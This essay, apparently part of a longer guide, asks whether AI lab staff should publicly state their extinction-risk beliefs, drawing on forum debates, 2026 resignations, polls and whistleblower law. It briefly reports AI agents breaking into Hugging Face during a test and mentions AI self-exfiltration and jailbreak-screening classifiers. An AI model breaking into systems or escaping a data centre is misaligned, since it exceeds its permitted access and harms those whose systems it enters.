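In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark offers lab staff a way past such a gap. Anyone who fears a backlash from signing the October 2025 letter can tell him privately that they will sign if, say, 5 or 10 colleagues do, though they have to trust him with their names. In the second lab, the second and third researchers each need two others. Neither will sign before the other, but if both commit, each has the other and the first researcher, and the remaining 97 then follow. Like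 the pledge to walk out, this is a conditional commitment, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting.

### A proposal on LessWrong

Buteau and Bagiński (2025) made the fullest public argument for the disclosure norm in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, posted on the forum LessWrong that September. They asked worried lab staff to say openly that they would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. They asked influential staff to get their lab to promise not to punish such statements, and to announce publicly if it refused. They wrote that the rest of the field should praise people who speak out when they join a lab and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join without speaking out.

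Their test is whether your colleagues can tell that you would prefer a ban to racing. A post, a comment or an endorsement of somebody else's statement is enough, and they don't think you need to call the race insane. They suggest you can keep the respect of colleagues who work on capabilities by saying "if any lab must win, let it be us" while supporting a stop for everyone.

They also worry about how silence affects the person who stays silent. Someone who joins with ambitious plans can gradually adapt to the lab until their only remaining justification for staying is that a worse person would take the job. If they have stated their beliefs publicly, other people can hold them to those beliefs.

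Buteau, who posts as Ishual, describes many private conversations with friends at labs that went much the same way. The friend agrees that asking for a rule that binds every lab is logically more loyal than nagging one lab to restrain itself, but says the "vibes are all wrong" and colleagues would react badly. When Buteau presses, the friend starts to worry about being fired. The dialogue is a composite written by one side, but it describes preference falsification well.

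It also undermines the request to distrust people who stay silent. If fear keeps most worried staff quiet, outsiders can infer very little about their motives from their silence, just as the legislator should have inferred very little about their beliefs. The two authors partly answer this by noting that an outsider can't tell a silent idealist from somebody who wants an interesting job with a good salary. That is a reason not to give silent people special credit for good intentions, but not a reason to think worse of them than of anyone else at the lab.

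Several lab employees responded by stating their views, including Gao and the Anthropic employee who might have quit "for decision theory reasons". Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, raised the most detailed objections. He and Soares argued about them at length.

### Whether a few voices would matter

Nanda did not think a ban was remotely achievable, or that alignment was so hard that every plan except a ban was doomed. He also thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the lab. He asked readers suspicious of his silence to remember that he might simply disagree with them.

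Soares replied that policymakers are confused about whether the race and its dangers are real, partly because people at the labs never say the world would be better off without the race. If each of them leaves it to outsiders to say so, policymakers and the public never get the signal they were looking for from insiders.

Nanda doubted that a few more names would change this. Famous scientists such as Hinton already warn about the danger, while lab chief executives don't call for a stop. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees made the stronger statement. Even if half of the labs' safety staff made it, the other half would disagree, and politicians would still see conflicting opinions.

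Soares granted that 50 might be hard to reach. But he thought a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say, which might in time let the head of the lab say it too.

Events since then favor Soares on the numbers. More than 1,200 lab employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. It asked for much less than a stop, so Nanda's guess of 50 may still be right for the third statement, but it shows that many staff were willing to sign something. Gao went further than the July statement and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged when Coxon resigned that September.

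It is less clear that brave employees caused the change. Altman said that same summer that the industry might have to pace itself, but this was after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own training in response. The breach seems to have moved him more than any forum comment did, although it may have helped that his staff were already discussing a slowdown.

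Nanda's comparison with Hinton also leaves out why an insider's statement is useful. A legislator who has heard Hinton knows that some eminent scientists are afraid. An insider with shares in the company, access to its unreleased models and a good reason to keep quiet provides different evidence, because people rarely invent reasons to shut down their own employer. A legislator who thinks nobody at the labs is worried would also learn a lot from finding out that insiders are evenly split.

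### What speaking costs inside the lab

Nanda worried most that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers. He thought this had already happened to some extent, because OpenAI had been through about three departures of safety staff and what looked like an attempted coup. He expected managers to listen less to employees who spoke out, though he wasn't predicting retaliation. He thought managers would prefer that employees kept quiet, as they would at almost any company that cares about its image.

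How much speaking openly harms an employee varies between labs. The Anthropic employee who took part in the debate regularly expressed such views at work and found that it did them little harm. Soares pointed to Evan Hubinger, who says similar things publicly and still works at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger was still leading alignment research there a year later, when he replied to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct.

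The decision also depends on how much influence a person has to lose. In the earlier worked example, a careful engineer removed 3 points of risk, each a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction. Suppose the engineer would lose a tenth of that influence by speaking out, and an international agreement would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. Speaking out is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an agreement by more than about one in 3.3 million. For a senior researcher with a thousand times as much influence, it would have to raise the chance by more than about one in 3,300. A single statement might not do that, although a senior person's statement would also have more effect. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that fear of losing influence is a weak excuse for someone with very little influence to stay silent.

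A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind wrote that he used to agree with Nanda and now agreed with Soares. He had come to think that hardly anyone judging "PR risks" acts on their own beliefs, because everyone is watching what others will tolerate. In that situation, he thought, working quietly from inside achieves little in the long run and may even strengthen the taboo, while a few people who speak honestly can break it. At OpenAI he had felt a "vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, though looking back he could often find nothing concrete worth fearing. For a while he feared being fired from a job he was roughly indifferent about leaving.

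He advised looking for something you could say that would make the company's leaders look clearly unjust if they fired you for it, so that the punishment would help your cause. Nanda agreed that firing someone for this would be unwise because it would create a martyr, and so didn't expect it to happen. Another commenter trusted the labs' judgment less and was willing to bet that they had already fired several people in ways that would look bad. Even if being fired helped the cause, that might be little consolation to someone with a family and a work visa.

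As evidence, the former employee cited Washington, where he thought the shift in opinion after ChatGPT had undone years of quiet influence. A critic objected that ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do, so the shift showed that people respond to demonstrations, not to courage. The critic thought the 2023 statement on extinction would be a better example, if someone could show that it had changed the conversation. This seems right, and the same difficulty arises with Altman. But people who see a demonstration still need it explained, and they turn to whoever has already been saying what it might mean.

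### Memos, podcasts and permission to speak

To change a lab's culture, Nanda would write an internal memo, share it widely, and post the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour in popular company channels. Most safety researchers have no public profile, so their colleagues wouldn't notice whether they had spoken publicly, but would be far more likely to see a comment in a company-wide channel.

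Soares agreed that for a low-profile researcher, a courageous attempt to change the culture from within is probably even better than a public statement. An internal memo can also break the deadlock in Kuran's model, because it lets worried colleagues find each other. But the legislator never sees the memo and goes on drawing the wrong conclusion.

They disagreed much more about people who do speak in public. Soares thinks most listeners to alignment podcasts hear lots of cheerful optimism and none of the horror that a serious chance of destroying everything should evoke. He would like guests to mention their real view as a friendly aside, then continue with the technical discussion.

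Nanda explained why few lab researchers state their risk beliefs in public. Large companies let staff talk to journalists only if they trust those staff not to produce an alarming headline. Press offices often demand the right to edit a podcast, and the hosts usually accept because they want to interview others from the same company. A researcher who causes trouble once may not get permission again. Some get around this by using jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for an AI that escapes from the data centre. Nanda says only true things in interviews and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile.

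He thinks audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. By that reasoning, the legislator should use the 5% figure instead of the 60% one. But he admitted that people who watched his interview with 80,000 Hours and thought he was speaking freely might draw some incorrect conclusions. He considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting.

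Soares thinks that at some point staying quiet to keep a lab job stops being worthwhile. If a lab lets a researcher give interviews only on the condition that they never say "I wish Earth would stop", he would rather the researcher resign and give that as the reason. Companies use alignment research as a main excuse for continuing, so in his view a lab that gags its alignment researchers is "alignmentwashing", or using them to look responsible. He also doubts that a lab that forbids its staff to repeat what many top scientists say would listen to those staff on anything harder. He expects that researchers who resign could do similarly good research elsewhere.

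Nanda didn't think a press policy revealed much. In a large company, the people who approve interviews are there to protect its image, not to judge whether the world needs to hear something, and the people he hopes to influence on safety work in other departments. A researcher who broke the policy would probably lose permission to do interviews, and only one who kept defying instructions would risk being fired. He also doubted that mass resignations would deprive companies of their excuse. Much of the ordinary work of making models do what users want could look like alignment research to a policymaker, and most of the people who do it would stay.

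Soares sensibly suggested finding out. Google might warn a researcher the first time out of bureaucratic habit. The researcher could then explain why stating risk beliefs differs from complaining about the climate impact of data centres, and see whether senior managers back the warning or withdraw it. If they withdraw it, every other researcher at the company can speak more freely, but if they back it, the researcher has learned something about the employer that nobody could settle from Nanda's guess about departments. Contracts can also restrict speech, so it makes sense to read them before starting such an argument.

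Whether a confirmed gag is a reason to leave depends partly on premise 4. It probably is a reason for a researcher who has an equally useful job on offer elsewhere. Someone whose value comes from access to a lab's unreleased models gives up more by leaving, and could stay and turn down interviews instead.

### Whether blunt warnings work

Some people keep quiet because they expect speaking plainly to backfire. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that this fear is mostly mistaken. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start wiping everyone out in as little as three years.

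Soares's other evidence is the response to his and Yudkowsky's book, which has "everyone dies" in its title. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. That is impressive for such a blunt book, but Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Most AI workers and most elected officials who were asked declined to comment, though some of those officials praised the book privately. Endorsing the book also doesn't commit anyone to supporting a treaty. Still, the private praise suggests that preference falsification is as common among politicians as at the labs.

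Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to be more explicit about extinction. When the governor vetoed the bill in 2024, a friend of his who had helped write it thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because even a mild bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought the mildness was part of the problem. In his view, politicians doubted that people who really believed everyone was going to die would ask for annual safety reports, so they took the bill for an attempt by big companies to shut out competitors.

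One critic argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and couldn't have won over anyone who mattered. Soares recalled thinking at the time that a blunter bill was less likely to pass but would do more for the debate, though he allowed that this could be hindsight. One bill's failure can't settle the question. The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" his or her picture of what people in Washington would accept, but added that the kind of courage shown in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

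In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares calls it cowardly to talk about terrorists with bioweapons if your real fear is superintelligence, or to say that even a very small risk deserves attention if you think the risk is large. He calls it courageous to say that nobody should be allowed to race toward superintelligence, but that you are building it anyway because you think you'll do it better than the next person. He thinks building it is perhaps a bit cowardly in that case, but the statement is not.

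You can state your beliefs politely and without being certain of them. One commenter who doesn't believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence still agreed that people should work out which position they have the courage to defend, and defend it without embarrassment. Another warned against treating contested claims as obvious. Undecided listeners may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots, so it helps to say which claims you expect them to doubt. The warning is sensible, and Soares mostly accepted it.

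### Staff who disagree

The disclosure norm asks people to state their own views, and many lab staff don't want a ban. One OpenAI employee in the 2025 debate considered dangerous superintelligence the most likely threat to humanity, but called the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades "tiny". They felt good about speeding up capabilities and opposed a pause because they thought it would withhold AI's benefits and let computing power accumulate until the pause ended. But they would happily support a ban, agreed in advance, on dangerous kinds of superintelligence. Another employee opposed both a ban and a pause, but thought it important that Gao could speak freely.

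A safety researcher who shared Gao's view of the race thought it might be better to pause later, when there would be firmer evidence of misalignment and AI systems might be able to do much of the alignment research during the pause. Calling for a pause too early could look like a false alarm and use up political will. The researcher had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause and now thought the letter was premature.

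One of the post's authors answered that experts can say a coordinated stop would be much better than the race while leaving the timing to politicians. The 2023 statement on extinction had no deadline, and people still cite it. This is a fair answer for the second statement, but making the third means calling for a stop now, so someone who wants a later pause has an honest reason not to make it.

People can sometimes judge a person's honesty about AI risk without agreeing on the risk itself. Someone who tells friends one thing and legislators another is misleading people, whoever is right about AI. A commenter on *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* argues that the question of who is truthful reduces to the dispute about AI itself, because people forgive the tactics of those they agree with. The commenter recommends arguing about the risk and leaving motives alone, which is good advice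 for most conversations but doesn't make that kind of inconsistency any less misleading.

### Pressure to overstate

A norm of stating risk beliefs in public can push people to overstate them. One commenter predicted that once safety researchers were expected to take a public stance, pressure to make extreme statements would become common, as it has with social justice.

The norm would also make declarations less informative to the legislator. Suppose it gets 90% of worried insiders to declare grave concern, but also half of those who aren't worried. If the legislator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an insider is worried, a declaration should raise that estimate only to 64%. It would have raised it to 100% under the original assumption that only worried people speak. Silence would lower the estimate to 17%, which would be unfair to the worried insiders who stayed silent.

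Buteau and Bagiński want to encourage sincere statements, but asking people to distrust silent colleagues is the part of their proposal most likely to produce insincere ones. A critic called it a threat by proxy. One of the authors compared it to the dirty looks someone gets for taking all the pizza at a conference, and said that nobody is owed respect. But dirty looks change behaviour, especially among people who most want the group's approval. Buteau and Bagiński also ask the lab to promise not to punish anyone. That would make it easier to speak and wouldn't reward any particular opinion.

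### The limits of expertise

Some people accept that researchers should warn of catastrophe but don't think they should call for a pause, because knowing how a model works doesn't make someone an expert on treaties, China or the economy.

Experts shouldn't claim more authority than they have. But a researcher can say that the race is reckless, that an international ban would be an improvement, and that they would support a ban if somebody proposed one. Saying they would support a ban takes no expertise in diplomacy, because it describes their own attitude. It is also useful to politicians, who might otherwise expect the labs' staff to fight a ban.

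The code of ethics of America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority when their judgement is overruled and lives are at risk. An engineer can say that a bridge is unsafe and should close without knowing where the traffic should go. AI researchers have no comparable code, and their evidence is usually more speculative than an engineer's, so they should also say how confident they are. The Anthropic employee did this well, giving a probability of about 70% that a moratorium of several decades would be a substantial improvement, and adding that it would also need to cover improvements in hardware and algorithms.

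### Not deceiving and volunteering a view

Most people accept a duty not to deceive, but few accept a duty to announce everything they believe. Some advocates go too far when they accuse worried lab staff of lying by staying silent, because a junior engineer who has never discussed the risk in public has not told the public anything false.

Silence can deceive if the listener has good reason to expect the truth to come up. A mechanic deceives a buyer if he knows the car's brakes are failing but says only, truthfully, that the engine runs beautifully. A safety researcher is in a similar position if she spends an hour on a podcast explaining promising alignment methods while privately thinking the whole industry should stop. So is a policy employee who briefs a legislator about bioweapons but leaves out superintelligence because it sounds strange.

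The duty is therefore strongest for people who speak for the lab's safety work or meet officials. The aside that Soares suggests would be enough to prevent the false impression. If their employer forbids even that, they can decline the interview or let somebody else brief the legislator. They would lose some influence, but Nanda estimated that interviews accounted for a small fraction of his influence.

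For everyone else, the reason to speak is more to warn people about a danger they can't see for themselves than to be honest. That reason is weaker when the warning would add little, and stronger when colleagues who share the fear are each waiting for someone else to speak first. An engineer with no audience can sign a statement they agree with, send Tegmark their estimate of the risk, or answer frankly when a friend asks what they think of their employer.

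## See what has happened when lab staff spoke

Nanda expected another public statement to go unnoticed, while Soares thought a few honest people could change what their colleagues, and eventually politicians, felt able to say. Several lab employees have since spoken publicly, most of them in September 2026. What followed is fairly easy to see, but the effect of their statements is harder to judge because other alarming news came out at the same time.

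### Two early cases

The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction, its *Statement on AI Risk*, to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create common knowledge that many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. The silent researchers in Kuran's model lack such knowledge. The heads of the leading labs had signed the statement, so their employees could sign too without much fear of annoying them.

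The statement had no visible effect on public opinion. In April 2023, 46% of American adults told YouGov (2023) they were concerned that AI might end the human race. When YouGov asked again that November, 43% did. But the statement gave later speakers evidence to cite. More than three years later, Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, cited it to show that fear of extinction is not a fringe view inside the companies.

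In the second case, OpenAI was asking departing employees in 2024 to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that spring, refused to sign, which according to Alexander could have cost him $2 million. After journalists published the terms in May, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares. In June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former lab employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks.

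That summer Oliver Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had used similar promises and had forbidden at least one person to reveal that the promise existed. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested shares and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. They said Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. They also described some old agreements as "unclear" about whether people could mention the terms. A former employee replied that their own agreement had been very explicit, and that Anthropic had now released them from it.

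These disputes are the clearest examples of public criticism changing what a lab did. The critics objected to a specific clause, and the companies could remove it without giving up much. Even here the cause is a little uncertain, because Anthropic had begun changing its contracts before Habryka wrote, though it told the public only after he did. The news about OpenAI probably prompted those changes.

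### September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). He said his warning was not a marketing stunt. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". This is first-hand testimony of preference falsification, though he didn't name anyone.

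Coxon's charge against Anthropic was narrower than many headlines suggested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh made much the same charge in a letter two months later.

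Hubinger, who was still leading alignment research at Anthropic, soon backed Coxon publicly and gave his estimate of over 10%. Marks, who leads another safety team there, also backed the account, but stressed that he was not speaking for the company. He wrote that today's methods can push a model toward better behaviour but can't reliably align it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

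Joe Benton published his account on 11 September, about two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, and was about to join METR. He wrote that Hubinger, his former manager, meant the estimate and had been working on the problem for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models.

Benton also described the dilemma his friends in the labs face. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He chose instead to check on the companies from outside. He thinks politicians are unlikely to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing, so he wants companies to disclose the pace of their progress, report accidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessments.

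Politicians reacted quickly. Within about 48 hours, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A week later, Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

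The White House was much less receptive. Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, which put him in conflict with industry leaders and Congress, according to Hallas (2026) in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*. The Speaker of the House and the Department of War also dismissed the concerns.

The companies' response was mixed. Amodei published his essay on pacing within days, and his rivals endorsed it. But on the day Coxon posted, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

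### What the statements caused

There is good evidence that Coxon's post prompted other insiders to speak. Hubinger and Marks replied to it directly, and Benton wrote that he had planned to explain his departure at some point, but that Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now". This is how a silence ends in Kuran's model. But only a few people are known to have spoken up this way, and the labs employ thousands.

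The post's huge audience is harder to explain. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignations over safety:

| Who resigned | From | When | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Leike had led the team meant to align superintelligence, so he was much more senior than Coxon, and his message was similar. The difference must come mostly from something other than seniority or the message.

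One likely cause is the break-in at Hugging Face. METR had published its investigation of the break-in in late August, less than two weeks before Coxon's post. Forlini thinks the incident gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Hubinger's reply probably helped too, because it's unusual for a senior employee to publicly confirm a departing colleague's worst claim.

Lichtenberg gives more weight to the backlash against data centres. Americans were about evenly split on them until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, polls found that at least 71% opposed having one built nearby. There was no such backlash to reinforce Hinton's warning when he left Google in 2023.

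Luck may have mattered as well. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right or that his post was better than Sharma's.

The political effects are uncertain for the same reasons. Cruz was plainly reacting to the post. But Sanders was already working on legislation, and the United Nations human rights chief called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety that same week, Fortune (2026) reports. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto the same bill, which years of hearings had failed to do. The timing fits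 that explanation, but it fits almost as well with the break-in being the cause. Amodei's essay was also partly a response to the break-in, so he might have written it without the post.

An employee deciding whether to speak shouldn't expect an audience like Coxon's. Sharma's is a better guide, though most people would reach a far smaller one. But employees can choose when to speak. If they prepare a statement in advance, they can release it in the week after an incident, when legislators and journalists are looking for somebody to explain what happened.

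### Polls before and after

Polls taken around that time seem to show a large rise in fear of extinction. The table below gives five results. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) quotes the October 2025 figure from a Yahoo News survey. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the June figure from the magazine The Argument. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) cites the figure from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned polling firm. The last two come from a Politico poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

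| Date | What respondents thought | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Around 1 June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (registered voters) | 27% |
| 9 September 2026 | Advanced AI is likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually | 64% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
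| Published 30 September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The two polls from before the resignation differ by 26 points, which is more than the gap between the first poll and any of the later ones. The polls' questions and samples differ too much for a comparison to show what effect Coxon's post had. For example, someone can be concerned that AI could threaten survival without thinking extinction is likely.

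Questions asked in more than one poll are better evidence, and they show less change. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In May, 71% of Americans told another pollster that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In October, 64% said so in a different poll (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). These two polls don't show a rise, although the pollsters may have worded the question differently.

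The strongest claim of a sudden shift comes from the Blue Rose data, which a Bloomberg journalist described as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. But the chart is dated the day after Coxon's post. If that is when the survey ended, most of the week came before anybody had read the post. Franzen also notes that a technology think tank has criticised Blue Rose for asking leading questions.

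Over a longer period, the share of liberals who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Three years of news could explain this, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any single statement. The split matters to anyone who hopes for an international agreement, because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A lab employee whose statement sounds like an attack on one party could make that support harder to win.

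In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many people already accept that there is a danger but don't vote on it. Many also support slowing AI down. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. So an insider may add more by explaining which rule would work than by repeating that the risk exists.

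### Why some people hear an advertisement

The Politico poll asked what people thought of AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone. About half thought the leaders believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Both polls asked about leaders, and people may trust an ordinary researcher more.

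Hubinger's post was received worse than that might suggest. According to Axios, people widely saw it as either a communications disaster or deliberate "fear marketing" a few weeks before a huge share sale. Newport treated it as a threat to kill billions of people. In July, a security expert had already called Anthropic's warnings pure hype, and *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) said the company presented itself as the only one people could trust.

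Some of the confusion comes from the number. Inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for being very unsure about something unprecedented. Most listeners hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. They then wonder why anyone who believed that would keep building the plane, and it's easy to conclude that the claim is marketing. The pragmatic argument is another possible explanation, but it rarely fits in a short post.

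Alexander's October essay answers three versions of the suspicion. The first is that companies talk about extinction to make their AI seem capable, since an AI that can kill everyone must also be good enough for office work. The second is that they want to distract from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular is that they want regulatory capture, with the government restricting AI to a few large firms. He thinks all three are clearly false.

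He argues that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried, and that people such as Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up or risked money to say so. He also shows that the leaders' fears are older than their companies. In a 62-page record from October 2013, Amodei debates strategy on AI risk with Yudkowsky and others, at a time when Amodei had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. He also thinks such a plot would be incredibly dumb. What happened in September partly supports him, since the warnings led to calls for a ban. But investors bought Anthropic's shares in November, so the warnings can't have frightened them very much.

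Alexander is convincing about sincerity, but a more careful sceptic can grant that everyone is sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they believed in them, while bootleggers supported them because they profited. A lab can employ hundreds of sincere people and still have lobbyists who prefer the rules that suit it best. It can also choose which of its true beliefs to publicise. Whatever Amodei believed in 2013, an equal slowdown preserves the leader's lead, and a costly licensing scheme hurts small competitors most.

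This version is probably right to some extent about any large company. The best response is to check whom the proposed rule would burden. Marketing is an unlikely motive if the rule would stop the speaker's own employer from training its next model. A rule that exempted the employer's current plans would deserve more suspicion, however frightened the speaker sounded.

### What contracts and the law allow

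Before saying anything in public, an employee should find out which promises they have already made. Four kinds of document matter most:

- A confidentiality agreement usually covers unreleased models, code and internal plans, and continues after the person leaves. It rarely covers a personal opinion about the risk, but it may cover the evidence behind that opinion.
- A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company. It often appears only in the papers that people receive on their way out, so current staff may never have seen it.
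- A share plan sets the date on which shares vest and says what the company can do with them afterwards. Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, two months before his first shares would have vested.
- A press or social media policy may require permission for interviews, even if it leaves personal posts alone.

People can often negotiate the second of these. A commenter who had run a startup told Habryka that non-disparagement and secrecy clauses are standard in severance agreements. Someone who refuses to sign usually gives up a few extra weeks or months of pay, not shares they have already earned. They can also ask the company to exempt statements about safety.

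The law protects reports to the authorities much better than it protects posts on X. California's SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, and can take it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the employee informed about what happens to the report.

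The law has two big gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and recruiters. It also doesn't cover statements to journalists or the public. Both gaps would probably have left Coxon's post uncovered. A journalist quoted by Forlini said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he revealed no secret wrongdoing.

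Other California laws are broader. They let any employee report a suspected violation of the law to the government, and they bar employers from controlling workers' political activities. The second rule might protect an employee who campaigns for a treaty, but it would not excuse leaking a document.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report security flaws or dangers to the public, and would bar companies from making them waive that protection. It's worth checking whether Congress has passed it, and in what form, before relying on it. Any federal law that overrode state AI rules could weaken SB 53.

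Some older federal laws protect employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, such as false claims about safety in a prospectus. Federal law also lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected crime. Anyone who plans to disclose information, rather than an opinion, should talk to a lawyer first.

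### How to word a statement

Forlini mainly criticized Coxon's post for giving the public nothing to act on. The post contained no documents, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. She thought more detail might already have led to some change, and the complaints about contracts succeeded quickly, which supports her view.

Part of this criticism is unfair. Confidentiality agreements forbid people to share screenshots and internal emails, and Coxon's complaint was about a race, not a hidden crime. Stanciuc reports that he never called the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. Forlini allows that a post without much detail may make it easier for others to speak, since they won't feel they have to prove everything. But people can say which policy they want without revealing secrets.

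A useful statement includes an estimate, its basis, the policy the speaker prefers and the speaker's financial interest. Each of the September statements had some of these. Hubinger gave the clearest estimate. Benton gave no number but listed detailed policies. Coxon said in an interview that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic but still owned shares in OpenAI.

Here is a short example, with invented details:

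> I test models at a frontier AI company. This is my own view, not my employer's. I think there is about a 15% chance that AI kills most people within twenty years. That is a rough judgement, and some colleagues I respect put the chance much lower. My main reasons are public. Nobody knows how to make an AI much smarter than us reliably do what we intend, and this summer AI agents broke into another company during a test. I would support a binding agreement that stopped every lab, including mine, from training more capable models until independent evaluators could check that it was safe. I own shares in my employer, and they would probably lose value under such an agreement.

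The estimate is for a specific outcome over a specific period, so nobody has to guess what "doom" means. Calling it a rough judgement makes it harder to mistake for an accident rate. The two reasons are already public, which avoids most confidentiality problems and lets a sceptic check them. By saying "including mine", the speaker responds to the suspicion that they want to hold back competitors, and the last sentence makes the direction of the financial incentive clear.

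Somebody who wants a later pause, or only better incident reports, should say that instead. They should also update the statement when their risk estimate changes, including when it falls, because a researcher who has publicly lowered an estimate after good news is more believable when they later raise it.

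## Estimate your influence inside and set conditions for leaving

Employees who speak out can lose some influence at work, and those who resign lose nearly all of it. How much they give up and premise 3 both depend on what they could have achieved by staying. People who take lab jobs to reduce the risk often expect to have influence without saying which decisions they expect to change.

### Five ways to change what a lab does

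The most dependable way to have influence inside a lab is to build something it wants to use. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called constitutional classifiers, in which separate AI systems screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to get past the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Running the model with it took about 24% more computing power, but Anthropic still switched on a version that May, mainly to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Sharma resigned nine months later, and the company kept the research.

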